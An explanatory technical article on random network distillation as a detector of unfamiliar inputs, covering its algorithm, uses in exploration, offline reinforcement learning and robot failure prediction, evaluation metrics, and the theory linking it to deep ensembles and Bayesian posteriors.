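# How Reliable Random Network Distillation Is as a Detector of Unfamiliar Inputs

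## How the score is computed and what a reliable one must do

Random network distillation (RND) is a machine-learning method for estimating how unfamiliar an input is to a trained model. It uses two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to copy the first one's outputs on familiar data. RND treats a large copying error on a new input as a sign that the training data contained few similar inputs.

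Deployed models regularly receive inputs unlike their training data. A hospital buys a different scanner, a lane-detection system is used in another city, or a speech recognizer gets callers with a new accent. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, treat such shifts as normal in deployment. An ordinary model often gives no warning that an input is unfamiliar. A classifier whose only classes are cats and dogs has to label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other, and it may do so confidently if the airplane shares a feature that separated cats from dogs. A separate novelty score could prompt someone to discard the answer, switch to a safe fallback or take over.

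### The algorithm

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses g for the target network and u for the predictor. Each network has K output heads, so it returns K numbers for every input.

1. Give g random weights and freeze them. Its outputs g₁(x), …, g_K(x) have no meaning. They only supply a fixed, complicated function of the input x.
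2. Train u by gradient descent on the familiar inputs, minimizing the squared difference ½ Σ (u_i(x) − g_i(x))², summed over all heads and all training inputs.
3. For a new input x, compute the RND score s(x) = (1/K) Σ (u_i(x) − g_i(x))², the mean squared difference over the heads.
4. Flag x as unfamiliar if s(x) exceeds a threshold.

If K = 2, the target might return (0.4, −1.1) on a familiar input and the predictor (0.5, −0.9), for a score of (0.01 + 0.04)/2 = 0.025. On an unfamiliar input, they might return (0.9, 0.3) and (−0.3, 1.1), for a score of 1.04. Training requires no human labels because the target g provides the outputs the predictor learns to match. Scoring an input takes one pass through each network.

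Papers differ on whether to average the squared differences, sum them or take the square root of the sum. The choice doesn't affect how single inputs rank, but it changes the threshold and can change the ranking when scores are summed over several time steps.

The method depends on the predictor having a high error on inputs unlike its training data, and nothing guarantees that it will. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), who introduced the method in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, point out that a good enough optimizer might find a predictor that matches the target on every input, such as one with the target's own weights. They tested predictors on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by training them on mixtures of zeros and one other digit. They varied the share of the other digit while holding the total number of images fixed, and measured the error on unseen images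 of that digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose. So ordinary gradient descent did not copy the target everywhere, at least on small images of digits. The experiment does not show how well the score separates one individual input from another.

### From exploration bonus to detector

Burda and colleagues wanted to make reinforcement-learning agents explore. Such an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, so it makes little progress when random actions almost never reach a reward. A common remedy is to add a bonus for novelty. The agent then learns from r = e + i, where e is the reward from the environment and i is the bonus. In a small environment, the bonus can be 1/n or 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited the state. Visit counts are not useful in a video game because the agent sees most screens at most once.

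Instead of counting visits, an agent can use its error in predicting what it will see next. This leads to the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent rewarded for prediction errors keeps watching a screen of static because its predictions never improve. With RND, the agent instead predicts a fixed network's output on the current screen, which involves no chance. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, the RND agent averaged 8,152 points at the end of training. The same learning algorithm averaged 2,497 without a bonus and 400 with a bonus for errors in predicting features of the next screen. That last agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, so near the doorway the agent could never predict which room it would end up in.

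This is good evidence that RND works as an exploration bonus, but weaker evidence that it works as a detector. Scoring errors matter less in exploration because when the score is too high somewhere, the agent goes there, the predictor trains on what the agent finds, and the score usually comes down. When a monitor lets a dangerous input through, no similar process corrects the mistake.

The idea is closely related to the one in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018), which added a random, untrainable "prior" network to each member of an ensemble. Burda and colleagues point out that if every training label is zero, fitting such a member amounts to distilling a random network. *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, by Ciosek and colleagues, then developed random priors as a general way to estimate uncertainty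 in supervised learning.

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, turned the bonus into a penalty. They worked on offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out. The danger there is that the agent overrates actions the recordings never show. Subtracting the score from the recorded rewards would do little, because the score is close to zero on recorded actions by design. They subtract it from the estimated value of the next action instead, and the agent learns toward

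r + γ E[Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)],

where Q is the estimated value of taking action a′ in the next state s′, b is the score, γ discounts the future, and E averages over the actions the agent might take. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) sets the two uses side by side: the term λb enters with a plus sign when the agent explores and with a minus sign when it learns offline, with λ setting its weight.

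Others use the score directly as an alarm. Choi and Chung (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Blurring*, tested it on images, and Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, run it alongside robots to predict when they are about to fail. (A policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns observations into actions.)

### Where prediction error comes from

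Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a network's prediction error can be high:

- *Amount of training data.* The predictor has seen few similar examples. This is epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would remove.
- *Stochasticity.* The right answer is partly random, like a coin toss. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more data does not remove it.
- *Misspecification.* The predictor lacks information it needs, or no setting of its weights can reproduce the function.
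- *Learning dynamics.* A good setting of the weights exists, but training does not find it.

The prediction error is useful as a novelty score only when it comes from a shortage of data. The fixed target g is meant to remove two other sources of error, stochasticity and misspecification. It returns the same output every time for a given x. The predictor u receives the same x, so it has all the information it needs, and the designer can make it large enough to represent g. A predictor with too few layers brings misspecification back. A deterministic target also does not remove randomness in x itself, so a stream of random observations may never become familiar.

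Learning dynamics still fully affect the score. Two inputs can occur equally often in training and still get different scores because g is harder to copy near one of them. The scale of the inputs also matters, since a frozen network cannot adjust to it. The first cause depends on which inputs the networks treat as similar, and these need not be the ones a person would call similar.

### Four things people want the score to track

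The uses above call for different quantities, though papers often use "novelty" or "uncertainty" for all of them.

An exploration bonus should reflect how rarely an input or its near neighbors occurred in training. The offline penalty should do the same for pairs of states and actions.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector should determine whether an input came from a different source than the training data. Li and colleagues distinguish this from whether the input is rare, since every data source produces some unusual examples.

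Epistemic uncertainty always concerns a particular task. An article on AIhub gives the example of a limousine shown to a classifier whose training data don't determine whether length or height separates buses from the other class. The limousine belongs with the buses if the criterion is length, but with the other class if it is height.

A robot monitor, finally, should track coming failure.

Römer and colleagues use a sorting task that makes a convenient example. A robot arm has to push colored blocks into boxes of the matching color. Suppose the training data contain only red and blue blocks, and consider four invented situations:

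| Situation | Rare in training? | From another source? | Uncertain what to do? | Does the robot fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red block at the very edge of the table, as in 3 of 10,000 training images | Yes | No | No | No |
| Blocks slightly wider than any in training | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A purple block | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps half the time |
| An ordinary scene, just before a push glances off the block | No | No | No | Yes |

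No two columns agree. An OOD detector should score the wide blocks above the glancing push, and a failure predictor should do the reverse. Römer and colleagues build this into their evaluation by sorting runs according to whether they succeeded and whether conditions were familiar. Of the four resulting groups, they want failures under familiar conditions to score above successes under unfamiliar ones. A perfect OOD detector would rank those two groups the other way around, so a change that improves the score for one purpose can make it worse for the other.

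Another difficulty is that the score from an RND model trained on raw images doesn't depend on the task. The purple block is a problem only because the robot has to sort by color. If it had to sort by size, the block would pose no problem, but the image would get the same score. Römer and colleagues bring in information about the task by feeding RND the policy's embedding (its internal vector for the observation) instead of the image. The score is also mathematically linked to the disagreement of a deep ensemble (several networks trained on one task from different random starts), though the proof assumes infinitely wide networks.

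### Measuring reliability

An input is flagged as unfamiliar when its score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that are flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of familiar inputs that are flagged. The true negative rate is one minus the false positive rate. Lowering the threshold raises both the true and false positive rates. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

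A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows that a detector can measure rarity perfectly without getting the best AUROC on an OOD benchmark. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one centered on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect rarity score increases with distance from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A score that increases with the input's value has an AUROC of 0.92. The rarity score does worse because it gives high scores to points like −3, which are very unusual but almost certainly came from the familiar distribution.

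The AUROC also doesn't account for how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 inputs, it raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. For this reason, the thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here under 2%, and recall is the true positive rate.

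Many papers report performance at one fixed threshold, often the one that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Some papers count the familiar inputs as the positives, which swaps the names of the rates. Choi and Chung trained RND on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. At the 95% threshold, RND rejected 0.8% of the house numbers, which is worse than the 5% that random scores would have rejected.

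The detector also needs a threshold, which the score alone does not provide. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes the score as an unnormalized distance whose rate of decline with repeated visits has no clear definition. A score of 0.3 may be high for one pair of networks and ordinary for another. Calibration sets the threshold from scores on known data, preferably data that the predictor did not train on. For example, one could record the highest score in each of ten successful robot runs and set the threshold at the largest of the ten. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, it is no more likely than the others to have the highest score of the eleven, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 11. Conformal prediction generalizes this reasoning, and Römer and colleagues use it to bound false alarms. The bound covers only successful runs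 under familiar conditions. It does not limit alarms on harmless novelty or missed failures. Estimating the rate of missed failures would require examples of failure.

A reliable score must meet different requirements for each use. If it measures rarity, it should fall steadily as the visit count rises, and inputs with equal counts should get similar scores. For the offline penalty, Nikulin and colleagues add that the agent must be able to find low-penalty actions by gradient descent. A score can prevent this even when it ranks actions correctly. If the score is used to judge an input's origin, it should separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones across many unfamiliar sources, using a threshold chosen without seeing any of those sources.

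A score for epistemic uncertainty should shrink as relevant data accumulate and should not reflect randomness that data cannot remove. Ciosek and colleagues also ask that an estimate be conservative, meaning that it never falls below the uncertainty of an ideal Bayesian reasoner with the same data. This protects against overconfidence but does little against false alarms, because a conservative estimate can still be far too high.

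When the score is used to predict failures, the timing of an alarm matters as well as its correctness. Römer and colleagues count failed runs as positives and report balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, along with detection time, the fraction of the maximum run length that passes before a correct alarm. Either figure is easy to improve at the other's expense. A monitor can gain accuracy by waiting until the failure is obvious, or shorten its detection time by raising an alarm at the first step of every run. They therefore propose timestep-wise accuracy, which gives a correct alarm less credit the later it comes. A monitor that always raises an alarm immediately and one that never does both score 0.5.

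## What the proofs guarantee

Ciosek and colleagues (2020) proved that the RND score is on average at least as large as the uncertainty of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Zanger and colleagues proved that for infinitely wide networks, half the score has the same distribution as the disagreement of a deep ensemble. Neither theorem implies that an unfamiliar input will get a high score. That depends on how similar the input is to the training inputs by the networks' own measure of similarity, which appears in the proofs.

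### Why the score is conservative

Giving the target random weights amounts to drawing a function g from a probability distribution over functions, called the prior. A reasoner who knows the prior and sees g's outputs on the training inputs can update by Bayes' rule. For a new input x, the reasoner's best guess at g(x) is then the posterior mean m(x), and the squared error the reasoner expects in that guess is the posterior variance v(x). The variance is zero on a training input, because the reasoner has already seen g's output there.

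The predictor u has to make the same guess from the same information. Its error splits into two parts:

u(x) − g(x) = (u(x) − m(x)) + (m(x) − g(x)).

Now square this and average over all the targets that agree with the outputs seen so far. The cross term drops out, because u(x) − m(x) is the same for all of these targets and m(x) − g(x) averages to zero. What remains is

average squared error = v(x) + (u(x) − m(x))².

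The last term cannot be negative, so the average error is never below the Bayesian variance. Ciosek and colleagues require this property of an uncertainty estimate and call it conservatism. It holds for the average over targets. With a single target, the predictor can match the target's output by chance at an unfamiliar input, and the score there is then near zero. Their method therefore averages the error over several targets and adds a margin based on how much the errors vary.

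Errors in copying a random function can reveal something about a real task if the prior is assumed to be a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. For such a prior, v(x) depends on where the training inputs lie but not on the outputs observed there. Someone who put the same prior on the task's true function would therefore have the same v(x) as the reasoner guessing g. How well this works depends on whether random networks are a sensible prior for the task.

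The derivation does not depend on training, so it holds for any predictor that has no access to g(x) itself, including one that has learned nothing. Suppose u returns 0 everywhere and the targets have variance 1 at every input. The average score is then 1 on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the score is conservative but useless as a detector.

A partly trained predictor can even score a familiar input higher than an unfamiliar one. Suppose the Bayesian variance v is 0.01 on the familiar input and 0.40 on the unfamiliar one, and the predictor misses the posterior mean by a squared distance of 0.60 on the familiar input and 0.05 on the other. The average scores are then 0.01 + 0.60 = 0.61 and 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45, so the familiar input looks more novel even though both scores are above the Bayesian variance.

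### When the score goes to zero

Besides being conservative, a usable detector must give familiar inputs low scores. Ciosek and colleagues prove that the score on these inputs goes to zero with unlimited data, a property they call concentration. They assume that the predictor is large enough to represent the target, that training converges, and that the functions are bounded and Lipschitz. A Lipschitz function has a maximum slope L, so its output cannot jump between neighboring inputs.

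These conditions limit how much u and g can differ at x when the training error is small. Suppose both have slopes of at most 1 and they differ by 0.2 at x. The difference can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it is still at least 0.1 everywhere within 0.05 of x. If 1% of the training inputs fall in that neighborhood, those inputs contribute at least 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 to the mean squared training error. A training error below 0.0001 therefore rules out a difference of 0.2 at x. As the training error approaches zero, it rules out any fixed difference.

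This works only where training inputs keep arriving. If the training data never come near x, the share of inputs in the neighborhood is zero and the training error puts no upper limit on the score there. A detector needs the score to be able to rise at such points, but the lack of an upper limit does not make it high. The only lower bound on the score is v(x), which can be zero far from all the data.

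In Ciosek and colleagues' one-dimensional linear example, every target is a straight line, g(x) = ax + b, and so is the predictor. Two training points, say at x = 0 and x = 1, determine a and b. The predictor then matches the target exactly, so the score is zero at x = 1,000 as well as at x = 0.5.

The theorems hold here. A reasoner who is certain that g is a line also has no uncertainty left after two points, so v(x) and the score are both zero everywhere. With only the point at x = 0, and with a and b drawn independently with variance 1, the reasoner would know b but not a, and v(x) would be x². At x = 1,000, the second training point therefore reduces the variance from a million to zero. The problem is the prior, which contains so few functions that two points are enough to identify g. A neural network target makes the prior much richer, but the score is still guaranteed to be conservative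 only relative to that prior, not to the real uncertainty about the task.

### Two kinds of similarity in wide networks

Zanger and colleagues replace the arbitrary predictor with a neural network trained by gradient descent, which lets them calculate the score instead of bounding it. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly training on one input changes the network's output on another.

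When gradient descent corrects the output on a training input x′, the output on x moves too, because both depend on the same weights. Let ∇u(x) be the list of numbers that say how much u(x) would change per unit change in each weight. The tangent kernel is the inner product

Θ(x, x′) = ∇u(x) · ∇u(x′).

If Θ(x′, x′) = 1 and Θ(x, x′) = 0.9, a small step that raises the output on x′ by 0.01 raises the output on x by 0.009.

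In an ordinary network, the kernel Θ depends on the random initial weights and changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, every random start gives the same kernel, and the kernel stays constant during training because, with so many weights, each one barely has to change. The network then learns like a linear model with a fixed set of features.

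A second kernel, the initialization kernel κ(x, x′), describes the network before training. It is the average of f(x)f(x′) over random initializations of the network f. It is large when random networks tend to give the two inputs similar outputs. At infinite width, the outputs of a random network form a Gaussian process with covariance κ.

Write ε(x) = u(x) − g(x) for the copying error, ε₀ for its value before training, and X for the set of training inputs. During training, the error at x changes at the rate

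dε(x)/dt = −Θ(x, X) ε(X).

Each training error pulls on the error at x in proportion to the similarity between the two inputs. If Θ never changes, this equation has an exact solution. After training converges, the error is

ε(x) = ε₀(x) − A(x) ε₀(X), where A(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹.

The network begins with some error at x and subtracts what it infers from its initial errors on the training inputs. On a training input the two terms cancel and the score is zero. Elsewhere, the error is a weighted sum of Gaussian quantities, so it is itself Gaussian, with mean zero. Its variance follows from the rule for such sums:

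Var ε(x) = κ_ε(x, x) − 2A(x) κ_ε(X, x) + A(x) κ_ε(X, X) A(x)ᵀ.

κ_ε is the covariance of the initial error. Because u and g have independent weights, κ_ε is the sum of their initialization kernels, which is 2κ if they have the same architecture.

### The match with ensemble disagreement

Now train an ordinary network f on the same inputs with labels Y. At infinite width it converges to

f(x) = f₀(x) − A(x)(f₀(X) − Y).

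Subtracting one network from another trained on the same data from a different random start cancels the labels. The result is their initial difference at x minus A(x) times their initial difference on the training inputs. The RND error has the same formula, with the untrained predictor and the target as the two random starts. It therefore has the same distribution as the difference between two members of a deep ensemble.

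The difference between two independent quantities with equal variance has twice the variance of either one, so the expected score is twice the ensemble variance. The theorem for networks with several heads includes the corresponding factor of ½. In the February 2026 version of the paper, Corollary 3.2, which covers a single output, omits this factor and gives the expected score as equal to the ensemble variance, although its proof sketch divides by 2. The factor doesn't change how inputs are ranked, so it matters only to someone who applies a threshold from an ensemble to RND scores.

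With one training point x₁, the matrices reduce to single numbers. Scale both kernels so that each input has a similarity of 1 with itself. (Rescaling the tangent kernel changes how fast training runs but not where it ends.) Let t be the tangent-kernel similarity between x and x₁, and k their initialization-kernel similarity. The random part of an ensemble member's output at x is f₀(x) − t f₀(x₁), and its variance is

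1 + t² − 2tk.

For a test point close to the training point, with t = k = 0.9, the ensemble variance is 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19. For a distant one, with t = k = 0.1, it is 1 + 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.99. The expected RND scores are 0.38 and 1.98, so the score rises here with distance as measured by the two kernels. If an input from a completely different source had t = k = 0.99, its ensemble variance would be about 0.02, and neither RND nor the ensemble would flag it as unfamiliar.

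The two kernels can differ. The variance equals (1 − k²) + (t − k)², so for a given k it is lowest when t = k. If training generalizes strongly between two inputs on which random networks behave quite differently, say t = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the variance is 1.63, up from 1.00 before training. It rises because training on the error at x₁ also shifts the output at x, where that correction does not apply.

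This small case also shows how large the excess in Ciosek and colleagues' bound can be. The Bayesian variance under the target's prior is 1 − k², while the expected RND score is 2(1 − k²) + 2(t − k)². Even when the kernels agree, the score is twice the Bayesian variance, because the predictor's random start adds as much error as uncertainty about the target. This doubling is harmless because it applies equally to every input, but the mismatch term, 2(t − k)², is a problem because it can differ between inputs.

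### Noise from the random draw

The calculations so far concern the expected score, but a user normally has one target and one predictor. With a single output head, the score is the square of one Gaussian number, so it will sometimes be close to zero at an input where its expected value is large.

Averaging over heads reduces this noise. Zanger and colleagues show that, at infinite width, the K heads behave as independent networks even though they share all their hidden layers. The score is then an average of K independent squared Gaussians, so it follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom, and its standard deviation is √(2/K) times its mean.

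| Heads K | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 141% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 32 | 25% |
| 128 | 12.5% |
| 512 | 6% |

The two test points from the earlier example have ensemble variances of 0.19 and 0.99. If their errors are independent, the nearby point gets the higher score about 26% of the time with one head and less than 2% of the time with eight.

The percentages describe variation from one random draw of the pair of networks to another. Once a pair is trained, an input gets the same score every time, so scoring it again does not average out the noise. If the score is too low in some region, it stays too low until someone trains a new pair.

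K heads correspond to an ensemble of K + 1 networks. Half the RND score with 512 heads has the same distribution as the sample variance of 513 separately trained networks, but RND requires training only one predictor. By the same formula, the variance estimated from a five-member ensemble has a relative standard deviation of 71%. This is a strong argument for RND if the heads are also independent in real networks, but there is reason to doubt that they fully are. Zanger and colleagues describe the independence as an artifact of the infinite-width limit, in which hidden layers learn no features. In a finite network, the heads influence one another through the layers they share, so their errors can be correlated, and adding heads may then remove less noise than the formula predicts. Extra heads also don't help when an unfamiliar input has a low expected score under the kernels, because they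 only make the estimate of that score more precise.

### A target that gives a Bayesian posterior

The variance of an ordinary deep ensemble is not the posterior variance of any Bayesian model in general, because its formula mixes two kernels. A Bayesian posterior uses one kernel for both the prior and the generalization from data. If κ_ε were equal to Θ, the variance of the RND error would reduce to

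Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Θ(X, x),

which is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with Θ as its prior. Zanger and colleagues get there by redesigning the target, following an approach that He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh had used for ensembles in 2020.

The tangent kernel is a sum over all the weights of the network, so it splits into a part from the last layer and a part from the earlier layers. The last-layer part turns out to equal κ, the kernel of the untrained predictor. The predictor therefore already supplies that part of the initial error, and the target has to supply the rest. The construction has four steps:

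1. Initialize the predictor and keep a copy of its starting weights.
2. Draw a second set of random weights of the same size, and set those for the last layer to zero.
3. For an input x, compute the gradient of the untrained predictor's output with respect to each of its weights. Multiply each entry by the corresponding random weight and add up the products. The sum is the new target's output on x.
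4. Train the predictor to copy this target as usual.

Software libraries such as JAX can compute the sum in step 3 without storing the full gradient. The initial error now has covariance Θ, and the error after training is a random draw from the posterior, centered on zero. The expected score equals the posterior variance, without the factor of 2. In the case with one training point, a fraction 1 − t² of the initial variance remains, and the mismatch between t and k no longer has an effect.

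Adding each head's error to an estimate of the posterior mean also gives a sample function from the posterior, so K heads provide up to K independent samples. The estimate of the mean has to come from a separate model trained on the real labels.

Zanger and colleagues call the result the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network, meaning that it is exact for a model whose prior is the tangent kernel. If a designer has no reason to think this prior fits the task, the new target makes the mathematics tidier but doesn't necessarily make the detector better.

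### A numerical check

Zanger and colleagues tested how fast real networks approach the limit by training two-layer networks of increasing width on 10 points from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution. On 5,000 test points, they compared the variance of a 512-member ensemble with the errors of one RND model with 512 heads, then repeated the comparison for the Bayesian versions. The average squared discrepancy fell sharply as width increased, and the drop was already visible at widths common in practice. Scatter plots showed the two quantities becoming more correlated and closer in scale. Some discrepancy would remain at any width because each estimate has a sampling error of about 6%.

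The test points came from the same Gaussian as the training points, so the experiment includes no OOD data. With only 10 training points in three dimensions, many test points are still some distance from all of them, so the comparison covers a reasonable range of uncertainties. But the experiment only tests whether RND agrees with an ensemble, not whether either one detects a change of source. The networks and data are also far smaller than anything a monitor would handle.

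### What the infinite-width results leave out

Training a finite-width network changes its tangent kernel. This is how the network learns which features of the input matter, and most of what people value in deep learning comes from that. At infinite width, the architecture and initialization determine which inputs count as similar before training begins. Such a network cannot learn, for example, that the color of a block matters and the lighting does not.

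Finite-width RND predictors learn features for copying a random function, while members of a deep ensemble learn features for their task. RND and ensembles should therefore diverge where feature learning matters most, though the theory doesn't establish by how much. Zanger and colleagues leave the finite-width relationship as an open question.

Labels also cancel from the ensemble variance, so an ensemble of infinitely wide networks trained to sort blocks by color would disagree on a purple block exactly as much as one trained to sort by size. RND matches this variance without seeing any labels because the variance does not depend on them. The equivalence therefore shows that an ensemble in this regime cannot recognize uncertainty specific to a task, not that RND can. The theorem also assumes regression with a squared error, whereas classifiers usually train with a different loss.

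Once training converges, the error is zero on every training input, so a state seen once gets the same score as a state seen a thousand times. The score can reflect visit counts only if training stops early, or indirectly through neighboring inputs.

Take a single training input that occurs n times, with Θ = 1. In the training equation, n copies have n times the effect of one, so after a training time τ the score has fallen to a fraction e^(−2nτ) of its initial value. For τ = 0.1, that is 82% after one visit, 37% after five and 2% after twenty. The score falls as n grows, as it should, but it falls exponentially, while the usual count bonuses fall as 1/n or 1/√n. It also depends on how long training runs. The posterior variance of a Bayesian model that allows for noise in its observations behaves more like a count bonus. If the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, it is 1/(n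 + 1) after n visits.

The proofs also assume gradient descent in infinitely small steps on the full dataset, while practical training uses small random batches. They treat the dataset as fixed, but an exploring agent keeps adding to it. The exact match with an ensemble requires the target, the predictor and the ensemble members to share one architecture. If the predictor is larger than the target, the variance formula still applies with the sum of their initialization kernels, but the factor of exactly 2 no longer follows.

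### Uncertainty about what comes next

Even a perfect score for a single state can miss an agent's uncertainty about what happens later. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a chain of states. The recorded data come from an agent that always took action a. The policy being evaluated takes a in states 1 and 2 but switches to an untried action b in state 3. The pair "state 1, action a" is in the data, so its RND score is close to zero. But the data don't show what happens after b, so the value of taking a in state 1 under this policy is uncertain.

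Their method, UVU, keeps the random target and changes how the predictor learns. Value functions usually learn by temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for the current step toward the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. UVU invents a reward for which the target g is the correct value function:

r = g(s, a) − γ g(s′, a′),

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is the discount. (Both networks also receive a code for the policy or task, omitted here.) The predictor u learns from this reward, and its squared difference from g is again the score.

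If the data cover everything the policy will do, u can recover g. If the data leave out an action the policy will take, the error at that action carries back to earlier steps. Suppose u and g differ by 1 on the untried pair "state 3, action b", and let γ = 0.7. The update for state 2 sets u(2, a) to r + 0.7 u(3, b). Since r = g(2, a) − 0.7 g(3, b), u and g differ there by 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. In state 1 they differ by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The squared errors in states 3, 2 and 1 are therefore 1, 0.49 and 0.24, so the agent gets a warning two steps before it reaches the untried action.

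At infinite width, half the expected UVU score equals the variance of an ensemble of value functions, and M heads match M + 1 networks, as for RND. The theorem also requires the matrix Θ(X, X) − γΘ(X′, X) to be positive definite, where X′ contains the next steps. For one recorded transition with Θ(x, x) = 1, Θ(x′, x) = 2 and γ = 0.9, this quantity is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, which violates the condition. Every upward correction of the current estimate then raises the discounted next estimate by even more, so both grow without bound. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues point out that temporal-difference learning has this instability anyway. In *An NTK Theory Approach to UCB Estimation in Semi-gradient TD Learning*, Wu, van der Vaart and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to a regularized form of temporal-difference learning. They derive an upper confidence bound on the value directly and show that a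 neural network can estimate it.

In the main UVU experiment, an agent in a grid world had to open a door of a specified color. The recorded behavior was competent when that door was on the south or west wall, but followed a fixed random network when it was on the north or east wall. After training on the recordings, the agent could reject four of the six colors at the start of each episode, and then received one of the remaining tasks. The data contain most combinations of task and layout, so detecting unfamiliar starting states helps little. The agent had to recognize tasks where its own plan differed from the recorded behavior.

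| How the agent chose which tasks to reject | Average return, grids up to size 5 | Average return, grids up to size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| RND with an added prior term | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

UVU matches the large ensemble, since their 90% confidence intervals overlap at both sizes. The figures are for the best policy found during training, and the researchers tuned every method on the largest grid. These choices may inflate all the absolute numbers, but they do not obviously favor UVU.

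RND did worse than random rejection at all six grid sizes tested. The standard way to account for future steps is to treat the RND score as a reward and train a second value function on it. With a fixed dataset, this fails for the same reason as subtracting the score from the recorded rewards, and the second value function never reflects untried actions that lie ahead. The added prior term in the table fixes much of this problem. It adds the RND score for the state and action being evaluated to the learned estimate, so an untried next action contributes its own high score. With this change, the same RND signal improved from below chance to within about 2% of the large ensemble on the smallest grid and 14% on the largest.

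## How the scale and choice of features change the score

The kernels in the proofs compare inputs as lists of numbers, so the RND score measures distance in whatever features and units the designer chose. Recording a length in centimeters instead of meters can change which of two inputs looks more novel, even though the objects are the same.

### A two-feature example

Let each input be a pair (a, b). The target is g = 3a + 2b. The predictor is u = w₁a + w₂b, and both weights start at 1. The training inputs are (1, 0) and (2, 0), so b is always zero during training.

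Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the copying error times the feature that the weight multiplies. The weight w₂ multiplies b, which is 0 on the training input (1, 0), so w₂ never changes. The initial error on that input is 1 − 3 = −2, so training raises w₁ until it reaches 3. After training, u = 3a + b, so the error is u − g = −b and the score is b².

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
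| (1, 0), a training input | 0 |
| (100, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.01 |
| (1, 10), the previous input with b in units 100 times smaller | 100 |

The point (a, b) = (100, 0) is 98 units from the nearest training input and scores zero, while (1, 0.1) is only 0.1 away and scores higher. This ranking is fine if b is a warning light that was always off in training, but it is dangerous if a is a vehicle's speed, because the detector would miss a speed far above any in training.

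The last row shows how units affect the score. If b is a length in meters, switching to centimeters changes 0.1 to 10 and raises the score ten-thousandfold, because the random initial weights don't depend on the units. With a threshold of 1, the detector would flag the input in centimeters but not in meters.

Changing a feature's units can also change how inputs rank, and therefore the AUROC. If a third feature c is also zero throughout training, and the target's and predictor's weights on it also differ by 1, then in the original units an input with b = 0.1 scores 0.01 and an input with c = 1 scores 1. With b in centimeters, the first input scores 100 and the second still scores 1.

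### Large inputs look novel before training

In this example, training removed the error along a. Before training, nothing has removed any error, and the score depends mostly on how large the input's numbers are. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* derives this for linear networks. Let θ be the predictor's initial weights and θ′ the target's, all independent with the same mean and variance σ². The error on an input x is

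u(x) − g(x) = (θ − θ′) · x.

Each component of θ − θ′ has mean zero and variance 2σ². The components are independent, so the expected squared error is

2σ²(x₁² + x₂² + …) = 2σ²‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input. With σ = 1, the input (1, 0) has an expected score of 2 and (10, 0) has one of 200, although the predictor has trained on neither. Averaging over several targets lowers the factor from 2 toward 1, but the score still grows with the squared length.

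In a linear model, training removes the error in every direction that the training inputs cover. The expected score of an input x is then 2σ² times the squared length of the part of x perpendicular to all the training inputs. In the two-feature example, that part is (0, b). Two features absent from training can therefore add very different amounts to the score just because one takes larger values.

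The same paper maps the scores of an untrained RND model over a two-dimensional space, where an ideal bonus would be equal everywhere. The scores' Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution averaged 0.0377, where zero is a perfect match. If the deviations are small, this means the scores vary by roughly 27% around their mean. An agent that starts exploring with such a bonus is therefore biased toward some regions before it has visited any.

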